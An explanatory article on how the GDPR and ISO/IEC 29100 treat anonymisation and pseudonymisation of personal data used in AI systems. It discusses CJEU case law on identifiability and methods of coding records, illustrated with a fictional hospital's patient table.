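# Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and consent in AI systems under ISO/IEC 29100 and the GDPR

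## Personal data and the two frameworks that govern it

Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and consent are three ways of handling personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Anonymisation tries to remove the link between the data and the person by altering the records until nobody can work out whom they concern. Pseudonymisation hides the link by replacing the name with a code, and somebody keeps the key that turns the code back into a name. With consent, the person agrees to a particular use of the data, which stays unchanged, including the name.

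Data protection law covers only personal data, so an organisation that truly anonymises a dataset may use it without regard to that law. An organisation that pseudonymises a dataset and holds the key must still comply. Consent is one way to satisfy the law, so it is relevant only when the law applies. Developers of AI systems want a great deal of data and seldom know the people it describes, so they have an interest in calling their data anonymous, but the law still applies if it is not.

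Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 29100, a voluntary international standard, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding European Union law.

### ISO/IEC 29100

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards through committees that include national standards bodies. ISO/IEC (2011) published the first edition of their privacy framework in December 2011. The second and current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Privacy framework* (2024), followed in February 2024. They describe it as a minor revision. It added a clause stating that there are no normative references, changed "secondary use" to "secondary purpose" in the definitions, updated the bibliography and incorporated a 2018 amendment. The framework's substance therefore predates the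 GDPR, and none of its clauses deals with machine learning. The earlier wording still circulates in Europe. DIN's *Information technology* (2020), the German standards institute's catalogue entry for the European adoption, lists the 2011 text with its 2018 amendment as current.

India adopted the new edition unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Security Techniques — Privacy Framework* (2024). The text consists mainly of definitions, an account of who takes part in processing, guidance on recognising personal data, and eleven privacy principles:

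1. Consent and choice: let people decide whether to allow the processing, except where they cannot freely refuse or the law permits it without their consent.
2. Purpose legitimacy and specification: have a lawful purpose, and tell people what it is before collecting their data or putting it to a new use.
3. Collection limitation: gather only what the purpose strictly needs.
4. Data minimization: process as little of it as possible, and let as few people as possible see it.
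5. Use, retention and disclosure limitation: keep to the stated purpose, and afterwards destroy or anonymise the data.
6. Accuracy and quality: keep the data correct, complete and up to date.
7. Openness, transparency and notice: publish clear information about policies and practices.
8. Individual participation and access: let people see their data, challenge it and have it corrected or removed.
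9. Accountability: document the rules, put a named person in charge, train staff and offer redress.
10. Information security: protect the data in proportion to the risk.
11. Privacy compliance: audit the processing and keep risk assessments up to date.

The third and fourth principles, collection limitation and data minimisation, seem similar, and the GDPR combines them. ISO/IEC 29100 separates them because an organisation can collect little personal data and still share it freely.

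ISO/IEC 29100 recommends that organisations apply all eleven of its principles and keep exceptions few, but no authority punishes an organisation for ignoring them. The standard also contains no numerical thresholds, such as how many people must share a set of attributes before a dataset is safe to release.

### The GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) replaced an older directive on 25 May 2018 and binds organisations directly in every member state. It also applies to companies outside the Union when they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Purely personal or household activity is exempt. "Processing" means almost anything done with personal data, from collecting it to erasing it. Training a model on patient records is processing, and so is removing the names beforehand, which means that even anonymisation needs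 a legal basis while it is under way.

Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The person the data is about is the data subject.

Article 5 sets out the core principles. Controllers must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. They must collect it for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation), hold no more than they need for those purposes (data minimisation), keep it accurate and secure, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation). They must also be able to demonstrate compliance (accountability). Purpose limitation is a particular problem for AI because developers often want to use data collected for another reason. However, under Article 5, further processing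 for scientific research or statistics does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place.

"Lawfully" has a precise meaning. At least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 must cover the processing:

- the data subject has consented to it for one or more specific purposes;
- it is necessary for a contract with the data subject, or for steps the data subject has asked for before entering into one;
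- it is necessary to meet a legal obligation on the controller;
- it is necessary to protect somebody's vital interests;
- it is necessary for a task in the public interest or under official authority;
- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, and the data subject's interests and rights do not override them.

The GDPR ranks consent equally with the other legal bases for processing personal data. Consent is the only basis that does not require the controller to show that the processing is necessary. ISO/IEC 29100, by contrast, makes consent its first principle and treats processing without it as the exception.

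Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Special category data includes data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also includes genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care under a duty of professional secrecy, data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and research with a basis in EU or national law. Anyone who processes special category data, such as health data, therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

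A supervisory authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for infringing the GDPR's principles, its rules on legal bases or special category data, or the rights of data subjects. The maximums for lesser infringements are half as high. People who suffer damage can also claim compensation, including for non-financial harm.

The EU is partway through amending this law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have changed the definition of personal data, among many other things. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' common position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the governments had kept the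 existing definition. Negotiations over a final text could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 regulation remains in force unchanged.

### Why following the standard does not prove compliance

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 29100 and still break the GDPR, because the standard often describes an aim where the law sets a rule. For example, ISO/IEC 29100 calls for a simple, fast and efficient procedure for people who want to see their data, while the GDPR gives the controller one month to respond, with two more for complex cases. A hospital that takes ten weeks to answer every request, and never tells patients that it needs longer, might satisfy the standard but would break the law.

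Parts of the standard depend on the law for their content. The second principle calls for a purpose that complies with applicable law and has a permissible legal basis, but only the law determines which bases are permissible. Following the standard in full therefore includes complying with the law, so an organisation's claim to do so cannot serve as evidence of legal compliance.

The GDPR has its own certification scheme, under Articles 42 and 43. A supervisory authority or the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, must approve the criteria, and certification does not reduce the controller's responsibility. Adopting an ISO standard protects the controller no more than certification does. It may still help slightly, since an authority setting a fine must consider the technical and organisational measures the controller took.

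The two vocabularies mostly translate into each other:

| Meaning | GDPR | ISO/IEC 29100 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about an identifiable person | Personal data | Personally identifiable information (PII) |
| The person it is about | Data subject | PII principal |
| Whoever decides why and how to process it | Controller | PII controller |
| Whoever processes it on the controller's behalf | Processor | PII processor |
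| Data that needs stricter protection | Special categories of personal data | Sensitive PII |
| Something has gone wrong | Personal data breach | Privacy breach |

The terms in the last two rows match less closely than the others. The GDPR's special categories form a closed list, whereas sensitive PII in ISO/IEC 29100 includes anything that could significantly affect the person, which in some countries includes credit card numbers. A personal data breach under the GDPR is a failure of security, such as a leak or an accidental deletion, while a privacy breach under ISO/IEC 29100 is any processing that violates a relevant privacy requirement. A company that reuses its customers' data for a forbidden purpose therefore commits a privacy breach even if nothing leaks.

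### Where personal data enters an AI system

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Developers set the parameters by training the model. The developer runs an example through the model, compares the output with the right answer, calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. For a model that predicts hospital readmissions, the right answer is whether a past patient was readmitted. For a language model, it is the next word, or fragment of a word, in an existing text. After enough repetitions, the parameters capture regularities in the examples and sometimes pieces of the examples themselves. The developer then normally freezes the parameters. People use the finished language model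 by prompting it, which means typing a question or an instruction, perhaps with a document attached. The model generates a continuation of the prompt, and its parameters stay the same.

Personal data can come in at six points:

- collection, when the developer gathers the examples;
- training, when the developer runs them through the model;
- the model itself, if its parameters retain something about particular people;
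- prompts, when a user types in a name or uploads a file about someone;
- outputs, which may repeat personal data or contain a new inference about a person;
- logs, the stored copies of prompts and outputs that a provider keeps.

A precaution at one of these points does not protect personal data at the others. For example, removing names from the training records does not remove a name that a doctor later types into a prompt.

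### A hospital with six records

Take a fictional hospital in Cologne. It wants to train a model that predicts which patients will be back within thirty days of discharge, so that nurses can telephone them first. Later it plans to give its doctors a chatbot, supplied by an outside company, for summarising notes and drafting letters. Its full records also hold treatments, laboratory values and the dates of any later admissions, but five columns are enough to show the problem:

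| Name | Date of birth | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renate Vogt | 14 March 1961 | F | 50667 | Diabetes |
| Monika Seiler | 2 September 1964 | F | 50668 | Diabetes |
| Petra Kessler | 27 May 1968 | F | 50674 | Diabetes |
| Uwe Hartung | 8 January 1972 | M | 50823 | Asthma |
| Stefan Ahlers | 19 November 1975 | M | 50825 | HIV |
| Markus Ebel | 30 June 1979 | M | 50829 | Depression |

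The name is a direct identifier because it points to one person by itself, as a social security number would. Date of birth, sex and postcode are quasi-identifiers. Thousands of people share each value, but very few share all three, and perhaps only one man born on 19 November 1975 lives in postcode 50825. Even if the hospital deletes the name column, a neighbour who knows Stefan Ahlers's date of birth can still find his row and read the diagnosis.

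ISO/IEC 29100 describes quasi-identifiers without using the term. In an example reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the attributes "female", "45" and "lawyer" may be enough to identify one employee within a company, but far from enough outside it. Even a surname can identify someone in an office yet be ambiguous in the wider population. Which columns identify people therefore depends on who is looking and what else they know, as it does under the GDPR's test of identifiability.

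The diagnosis is special category data, and it is what an intruder would want to learn. A rare enough diagnosis could also be a quasi-identifier.

The patients are the data subjects. The hospital is the controller for both the model and the chatbot because it decides to build one and buy the other. A cloud company that the hospital hires to run the training on its instructions is a processor. The chatbot supplier is also a processor as long as it only answers the doctors' prompts on the hospital's behalf. If it starts using the logged prompts to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use because it is choosing the purpose itself. It then needs its own legal basis and, since the prompts concern patients, an Article 9 exception.

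The hospital also has obligations, because it collected these records to treat people, and training a prediction model is a different purpose. If it counts as a public authority, it cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing its public tasks, which leaves it five legal bases. Whether it could be fined for choosing the wrong one would then depend on German law, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its public bodies can be fined.

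## When a person counts as identifiable

The Cologne hospital's records are personal data under Article 4(1) of the GDPR if they relate to a person and that person is identified or identifiable. If either condition fails, the data is anonymous.

### Information that relates to a person

Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. One of these links is enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the Board adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, give examples of each. A medical record relates to the patient through its content, because it describes the patient. The value of a house relates to the owner through its purpose when a tax office uses it to calculate the owner's tax. A taxi firm may track its cabs only to plan better routes, but the data relates to the drivers through its effect, because it also shows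 when they take breaks and the firm could treat them differently as a result.

Statistics about groups can also relate to individuals if someone can work out one person's value from the totals. Patient records plainly relate to patients, so the difficult question for the hospital is whether the patients are identifiable.

### Identifying someone without a name

Identifying a person means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A name is only one way to distinguish someone. The EDPB gives the example of a street camera that shows several people in black suits and several people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog. The suit and the dog together identify that person on that street, even if nobody watching knows who they are.

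The same reasoning applies to online advertising. Suppose several websites send an advertising company a code based on the technical features of each visitor's device, and a list of the pages the visitor has read. The visitor is identifiable to the company even though it never learns their name, because it can recognise them on every site, build a profile of them and choose which adverts to show them.

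Recital 26 of the GDPR supports this reading by listing "singling out" among the means of identifying a person. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles. All six rows in the hospital's table are unique, but a row identifies a patient only if someone can use it to pick that patient out and treat them differently. Under the EDPB's draft, a unique record fails one of the three technical criteria for anonymity, but the controller may then show that nobody could single out the person behind it.

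### Means reasonably likely to be used

People can be identifiable even if nobody has identified them yet. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, this depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, directly or indirectly. The relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology and how it is developing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has added that a means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

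A person can count as identifiable even if the holder of the data cannot re-identify them itself. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company discovers that a particular technique would re-identify the people in its data. Its business partner could not carry out the technique but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique counts as one of the partner's means of identification.

### The absolute view and the relative view

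Suppose the hospital replaces the names with codes, keeps the list that matches codes to names, and sends the coded records to someone else. The hospital can still identify the patients, but the recipient may not be able to. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the recipient holds personal data.

On the absolute view, which some lawyers call objective, it does:

1. Article 4(1) requires that the person be identifiable, but does not specify by whom.
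2. Recital 26 counts the means of the controller and those of "another person".
3. One person with realistic means of identification is therefore enough, and the data is personal for everyone who holds it.

On the relative view, it depends on the recipient:

1. Recital 26 counts only means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the time they take.
2. These differ between holders. The hospital can look up a code in seconds, while an outsider may have no way of doing so.
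3. The same file can therefore be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the outsider.

The answer depends on what "another person" means. If it means anyone, the hospital's list makes a person identifiable for every recipient. If it means someone whose help the recipient could realistically obtain, the list matters only when the recipient can get access to it. According to the European Law Blog (2024), the relative view narrows the concept of personal data and weakens data protection.

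### Three cases before 2025

The CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) concerned websites run by German federal institutions. To defend against attacks, most of the sites logged each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, along with the time and the page. Breyer objected to this logging. His address was dynamic, so it changed with every connection, and only his internet provider could match it to him. Germany's Federal Court of Justice described both views and asked whether the address was personal data for the website operator.

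The judges held that the identifying information does not all have to be held by one person. On the absolute view they could have stopped there, since the provider could identify Breyer. Instead they asked whether the operator could realistically obtain the provider's information. German law did not let the provider give it to the operator directly. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could apparently go to the competent authority, which could get the information from the provider and bring a prosecution. If the German court confirmed that the operator could do this, the address was personal data for the operator. The result favoured Breyer, but it depended on what this operator could do.

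In 2023 the CJEU returned to this question in a case about vehicle identification numbers. A trade association for vehicle parts dealers had sued the manufacturer Scania in Cologne for better access to repair information, including these numbers. A manufacturer gives each vehicle its own number, and the registration certificate shows it next to the holder's name and address. The court held that the number is not personal data in itself but becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a particular person. If the dealers could do so, the number was personal data for them and also, "indirectly", for Scania when it made the number available to them, even if it was not personal data in Scania's own hands. A sender therefore cannot treat data as non-personal just because it cannot identify the person itself, if the recipient reasonably can. *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification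 Numbers constitute "Personal Data"*, by the law firm Matheson, notes that the judges still avoided stating clearly which of the two views they were applying.

OC v Commission, which the CJEU decided in March 2024, concerned a press release in which OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, announced that it had uncovered a fraud by an unnamed Greek scientist. The release described her as young and promising, put her grant at about €1.1 million and mentioned that her father worked at the university that received it. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. The General Court, the EU's lower court, disregarded this because he was a specialist who already knew about her and not an average reader. The CJEU overturned the judgment because information can be personal data even if readers need to combine it with other information to identify the person, and OLAF's readers included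 investigative journalists.

OLAF knew who the scientist was. On the absolute view, that alone would have made the press release personal data, but the judges examined what its readers could find out. Wahl (2025) reports in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* that the General Court later awarded the scientist, who by then had been found innocent of all the charges by Greek courts, €50,000, partly because OLAF had processed her data unlawfully.

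### EDPS v SRB

The CJEU addressed the choice directly in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) (*EDPS v SRB*). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it wrote down the capital of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and transferred the bank to a competitor. It then had to decide whether to compensate the shareholders and creditors. The consultancy Deloitte had assessed whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency, and the SRB invited the shareholders and creditors to comment.

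People first registered with proof of their identity and their investment. Those who qualified could answer seven questions on an online form, and the system gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. It removed duplicates, sorted the rest and gave Deloitte the 1,104 that concerned the valuation. Deloitte saw the comments and their codes, but only the SRB could use a code to find the author's name in the registration data.

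Participants complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB had breached its duty to tell people who would receive their data. The SRB argued that Deloitte had received no personal data. In 2023 the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision because the EDPS had not considered whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The EDPS appealed with the support of the EDPB, while the European Commission supported the SRB. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

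On 4 September 2025 the CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment. It first held that the comments related to their authors. An opinion expresses a person's thinking, so it is necessarily linked to that person. An examiner's remarks on an exam paper, for example, relate to the examiner as well as the candidate. The EDPS therefore did not have to analyse the comments' content, purpose and effect any further.

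The judges rejected the absolute view of identifiability. The comments were personal data for the SRB because it could match the codes to names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not undo the SRB's safeguards and those safeguards prevented it from attributing comments to people, including by cross-checking them against other information. The judges reasoned that Recital 26's guidance on cost, time and technology would have no practical effect if coded data were always personal for everyone. They added that some duties, such as informing the data subject, require the controller to know who that person is, so the law cannot impose them on an organisation with no way of finding out. They took "another person" to mean only someone who has, or may have, access to the means of identification. They did not decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

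The SRB lost on the remaining issue, the duty to inform. When a controller collects data from people, it must tell them who will receive it, partly so that they can decide beforehand whether to hand it over at all. The duty is part of the relationship between the controller and the data subject, so the judges assessed identifiability at the time of collection and from the SRB's perspective. Whether Deloitte could later identify the people made no difference. If it did, nobody could tell whether a privacy statement was adequate until after the transfer.

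Article 13 of the GDPR contains the same duty. If the hospital plans to send coded records to outsiders, it must tell patients about these recipients when it collects the data, even if the records will be anonymous for the recipients.

The judgment does not make coded data anonymous for every independent recipient. The legal scholar Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, warned against reading it that way and identified two gaps. The judges considered only the SRB's intended recipient, not others, such as an intruder who might steal the comments from Deloitte. They also did not settle whether singling out alone rules out anonymity, and they attached no importance to the fact that some of the comments were unique. Stalla-Bourdillon would treat uniqueness alone as decisive only where the potential for harm is significant, as in profiling.

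### Limits in the EDPB's draft

The EDPB argued for the absolute view in court and lost. In its draft guidelines, it accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, but it limits how far an organisation can benefit from this.

Data can become personal through onward transfer, even if the current recipient cannot identify anyone from it. This happens when the recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data on and one cannot rule out that the next recipient has realistic means of identification. The data is then personal for that transfer, for whatever the next recipient does with it and, indirectly, for the organisation that passes it on. This combines the Scania ruling with a passage in EDPS v SRB. The threshold is low because the sender has to rule out identification, rather than the data subject having to show that it is likely.

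Data that are personal for a controller are also personal for a processor acting on its behalf. If an agency analyses customer records for a retailer that can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. The same applies to the cloud company that trains the hospital's model on the hospital's instructions, even if the company sees only codes. Without this rule, a controller could escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work. However, the CJEU has not endorsed the rule. In EDPS v SRB, the EDPS argued that Deloitte's contract with the SRB meant that identifiability had to be assessed from the SRB's perspective, but the judges decided the appeal without examining that argument.

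A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition. The parties can change or ignore it, so the EDPB allows it only as a supplement to technical measures. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, because motives are hard to prove and may change, and an employee can identify someone by accident. The relevant comparison is between the value of the identities to the recipient and the cost and risk of discovering them.

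The EDPB's treatment of illegal means is harder to reconcile with the case law, since the CJEU excludes means that the law prohibits. The EDPB presumes that people obey the law, but concrete evidence such as weak enforcement, poor security or earlier breaches in similar situations can rebut the presumption. In its example, a media company wants to share coded information with a public authority, which can be expected to obey the law. But the company's network security is out of date, and hackers have broken into comparable firms. Criminals abroad could intercept the shared data and steal the originals, so the data is not anonymous from their perspective. The EDPB's argument is reasonable, because an unenforced law does little to reduce the risk of identification, and the CJEU ultimately asks whether that risk is insignificant in reality.

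Anonymous data may also become personal again as technology improves and more information becomes available, so the EDPB recommends periodic checks. If even one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the holder must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles that person's record separately.

### The wider wording of ISO/IEC 29100

In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 29100, personal data includes any information that "is or might be" linked to a person, directly or indirectly. Under a note to the definition, a person's identifiability depends on all the means of identification that the holder or "any other party" can reasonably use. This is broader in one respect than Recital 26 of the GDPR, which includes only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

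Read literally, the standard comes close to the absolute view, because the other party does not need any connection with the holder. A narrower reading is possible, since the 1995 directive that applied in Breyer also referred to "any other person" and the CJEU still asked what the website operator could do. However, the CJEU has no role in interpreting ISO/IEC 29100, so an organisation that wants to follow the standard safely should use the literal reading.

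### Coded patient records at a research institute

Suppose the hospital sends its coded records to an independent institute that studies why patients return to hospital. The hospital keeps the list of names and will not share it. The institute chooses its own research questions and methods, so it is a separate organisation, not a processor. The EDPB uses almost the same example and concludes that one must judge the records from the institute's perspective.

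If the records still contain the full date of birth, sex and postcode, they are probably personal data for the institute, even if they are coded. The institute could find Stefan Ahlers's birthday and address elsewhere and match them to his record. EDPS v SRB requires this kind of cross-checking.

The hospital could instead supply only the decade of birth, the sex and the city. Ahlers would then match Uwe Hartung and Markus Ebel on all three. If the treatments, laboratory values and readmission dates do not identify him either, and the institute has no legal way to obtain the list, the records may be anonymous for the institute. It could then study them without a legal basis or an Article 9 exception. But if the institute planned to pass the records to a health insurer, which could match the treatments and dates to its own claims, they would become personal data for the transfer, for the insurer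 and, indirectly, for the institute.

Under the absolute view and a literal reading of ISO/IEC 29100, the institute holds personal data in every version of the example because the hospital can always look up the codes. The hospital can identify the patients, so on either view it needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to send the records, and it must tell patients about the institute.

### Objections to each view

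The main objection to the absolute view is that it covers too much. Somebody can identify the person behind almost any record, so an organisation would have legal duties towards people it has no means of finding. Even the EDPS (2025) conceded in its pleading to the CJEU that counting every conceivable identification would make data protection law "borderless and unenforceable". The EDPS proposed judging the risk objectively in its actual context. It considered it artificial to assess the SRB and Deloitte separately, because they were working together on the same consultation and the SRB had shared everything needed to identify the respondents except the list of names.

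This reply avoids the over-reach, but if the relationship between two organisations decides the outcome, one organisation's ability to identify the people in the data no longer makes that data personal for everyone. The EDPS itself distinguished the SRB's case from Breyer and Scania, where the identifying information was further away from the holder.

Defenders of the absolute view have a better answer to the objection about impossible duties. Article 11 of the GDPR already releases controllers from several duties when they cannot identify the data subject, and it would have little purpose if data were never personal for such controllers. Stalla-Bourdillon observes that the CJEU did not explain how its standard for anonymity differs from the standard in Article 11.

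The relative view has the opposite weakness, because data may lose its protection as it passes from one organisation to the next. The EDPS argued that anonymising data would become too easy, since a controller could give the records to one organisation and the identities to another. The status of the data would depend on many recipients whom nobody can foresee. The EDPB added that companies could then publish coded data or send it abroad without restriction.

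The CJEU held that data that is anonymous for one recipient is not automatically anonymous for the next. If later recipients may have realistic means of identifying people, the GDPR applies to the transfer and to what they do with the data. The original controller also remains bound by the GDPR throughout. This closes the legal gap, but in practice it relies on each holder to assess correctly whether the next one can identify people. An institute that wrongly believes its records are anonymous will not tell patients that it has them, so patients who are unaware of the records cannot complain.

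Much therefore depends on who has to prove that data is anonymous. The EDPS wanted the CJEU to confirm that the controller bears this burden, but the judges had already decided the appeal on other grounds and did not rule on the question. Stalla-Bourdillon infers from their wording that the burden falls on whoever claims that the data is anonymous.

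## Pseudonymisation as the replacement of identities with codes

The Cologne hospital replaces names with codes before it sends records to the research institute. That step alone does not pseudonymise the records under the GDPR or ISO/IEC 29100, because pseudonymisation also depends on what else the records contain and who can link the codes back to the names.

### The two definitions

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that it "can no longer be attributed to a specific data subject without the use of ...". The additional information is usually a list that matches codes to names, or a cryptographic key. The organisation must keep it separately and protect it with technical and organisational measures, so that nobody attributes the data to an identified or identifiable person.

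Clause 3.22 of ISO/IEC 29100, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes pseudonymisation as a process that "replaces identifying information with an alias". Clause 5.4.5 adds two conditions. The attributes that remain beside the alias must not be enough to identify the person, and the aliases must not be reversible with reasonable effort by anyone except those who assigned them.

| | GDPR, Article 4(5) | ISO/IEC 29100, clauses 3.22 and 5.4.5 |
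|---|---|---|
| The name | Must go, but nothing has to replace it | An alias must replace it |
| The rest of the record | Must not point to a specific person without additional information | Must not be enough to identify the person |
| The list or key | Separate storage and protective measures | No storage rule, but others must be unable to reverse the alias with reasonable effort |
| Who may do it | Not specified | The controller or the data subject, who might use a service under an alias |

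Both ISO/IEC 29100 and the GDPR require that the rest of the record not identify the person, a condition that is easy to overlook. They differ on how to protect the list that links codes to identities. The GDPR requires the list to be kept separately, so a hospital that stores it in the same folder as the coded records fails the GDPR's definition even if no outsider ever gains access. On this point, ISO/IEC 29100 requires only that outsiders be unable to reverse the codes.

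Deleting the list does not by itself make the data anonymous either. Stefan Ahlers's date of birth would still be in his row after the hospital had shredded its list. ISO/IEC 29100 treats aliases with a destroyed list as a form of anonymisation, but only if both conditions still hold and nobody can link the records any longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), a consultation draft, likewise treat such data as anonymous only if it meets the ordinary conditions for anonymity.

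### Why coded records stay linked

When a hospital gives a patient the same code at every visit, the patient's records can be linked to one another. The hospital wants this because a developer can only learn which patients come back by seeing that the patient in February and the patient in May are the same person. ISO/IEC 29100 calls this property linkability, and anonymisation removes it.

Linkability also creates a risk that grows with the amount of data attached to one alias. Suppose the hospital admits 100 patients on 3 February. A colleague who knows that Ahlers was among them can narrow his alias down to 100 codes. If the colleague also knows that Ahlers returned on 12 May, the second date almost certainly identifies his code. Even if ten of the other 99 patients each came back once in the following year, on days spread evenly, the chance that any of them returned on 12 May is about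 3%. The risk is even higher in a small group, such as the patients of a single ward.

The EDPB therefore wants controllers to use the same code across as few records as possible. A "person pseudonym" stays the same across all the records an organisation holds about someone. A "relationship pseudonym" covers one role, so a nurse who is also a patient has two codes. A "transaction pseudonym" changes with every event and gives the most protection.

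The hospital may not need a lasting code for each patient. It could work out for each stay whether the patient returned within thirty days, add the answer as a column, and then give every stay its own code or none. The developers could still train the model on that column, but nobody could use the codes to link a patient's stays. This would not work if the developers wanted the model to learn from a patient's whole history.

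Linking is harder when two hospitals want to combine their records, because both must give a shared patient the same code. The EDPB generally advises against sharing one secret key, since each hospital could then identify the other's patients and the key could be stolen from either. A trusted service provider can assign the codes instead. The hospitals send it only the identifiers, each with a temporary record number, and it returns the codes without seeing any diagnoses. If even the names are too sensitive to send, the hospitals can first turn them into codes with a shared key, and the provider then recodes those with its own key.

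### Five ways to make a code

To pseudonymise records with random codes, the hospital draws a code for each new patient, checks that nobody else has it, and records the pair in a lookup table. The code has no mathematical connection to the name, so an attacker cannot calculate one from the other. The weak point is the table, which contains personal data on every patient and grows with the dataset. Anyone who steals it can identify all of them. Numbering patients 1, 2, 3 is simpler, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes in *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019) that the sequence can reveal the order in which people were added to the data.

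**Plain hashing.** A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. The same input always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly run the function backwards. That sounds ideal, since it needs no table. But an attacker can run it forwards on every possible input. If the hospital hashed dates of birth, the attack would take three steps:

1. List every date in the past 80 years. There are 80 × 365 = 29,200 of them, plus 20 leap days.
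2. Hash each date and store the result beside it.
3. Look up every hashed date in the hospital's file.

The attacker does the first two steps only once, because the same list works for every patient. ENISA reports that an ordinary laptop hashed all 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses in 2 minutes and 16 seconds, or about 32 million a second. At that rate, hashing 29,200 dates takes roughly a thousandth of a second. Hashing date of birth, sex and postcode together helps little, since two sexes and 100 postcodes give 5.84 million combinations, which take a fifth of a second. A deliberately slow hash function, of the kind the EDPB recommends as a building block, would not be enough by itself. Even at one second per date, the attacker would finish in about eight hours.

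Email addresses have the same weakness, because people publish them and others can guess them. According to ENISA, companies nevertheless often share customers' addresses with third parties after only hashing them, for example to find out which customers they have in common.

In **keyed hashing**, the hospital mixes a secret key into the calculation. An attacker who lists all 29,200 dates can no longer compute their codes without guessing the key. The EDPB gives the date on which the hospital ran the procedure as an example of a bad key, and a random string of 20 letters and digits as an example of a good one. If the string mixes upper and lower case, there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible keys, and the laptop would need more than 10²⁰ years to try them all. The hospital can also use a different key for each project, so that codes from different projects do not match. To find the patient behind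 a code, the hospital recomputes the codes of all its known patients and looks for the match.

The key does not protect identities if an attacker can use the hospital's own system to code names of his choice. The EDPB therefore recommends strictly controlling access, capping the number of requests and logging them.

**Encryption.** Encryption also uses a secret key, but the holder of the key can turn a code directly back into the name. This suits a hospital that often needs to contact patients, and it requires no table. However, a thief with the key can decrypt every code without needing a list of patients to try. Some forms of encryption preserve the original format, so a ten-digit patient number becomes another ten-digit number that older software still accepts.

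**Tokenisation** is a commercial term, common in the payments industry, for replacing a sensitive value with a stand-in called a token. Many systems draw the token at random and keep the pair in a protected database, which makes them lookup tables. Others calculate the token by format-preserving encryption. A product has the strengths and weaknesses of the method it uses, so a buyer has to ask which one that is. In language models, "tokenisation" has the unrelated meaning of cutting text into the fragments that the model processes.

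Codes made with a secret key or random table can still reveal how often a value occurs. If the hospital always used the same code for a given diagnosis, the most common code would probably stand for one of the most common diagnoses. ENISA calls inferring values this way guesswork, and an attacker can do it without access to the coding function.

### The hospital's table with codes

The hospital draws random codes, shuffles the rows so that their order gives nothing away, and stores the list of names in another system:

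| Code | Date of birth | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3V8 | 19 November 1975 | M | 50825 | HIV |
| 9TCM | 27 May 1968 | F | 50674 | Diabetes |
| K5XA | 14 March 1961 | F | 50667 | Diabetes |
| 2WQR | 30 June 1979 | M | 50829 | Depression |
| E7PD | 2 September 1964 | F | 50668 | Diabetes |
| 6LNB | 8 January 1972 | M | 50823 | Asthma |

The staff who keep the list can identify all six patients. Ahlers's neighbour can still find him by his date of birth, and a health insurer can find him by his treatments. A doctor who treated one of the patients might recognise the laboratory values in the full record, and patients could find their own records.

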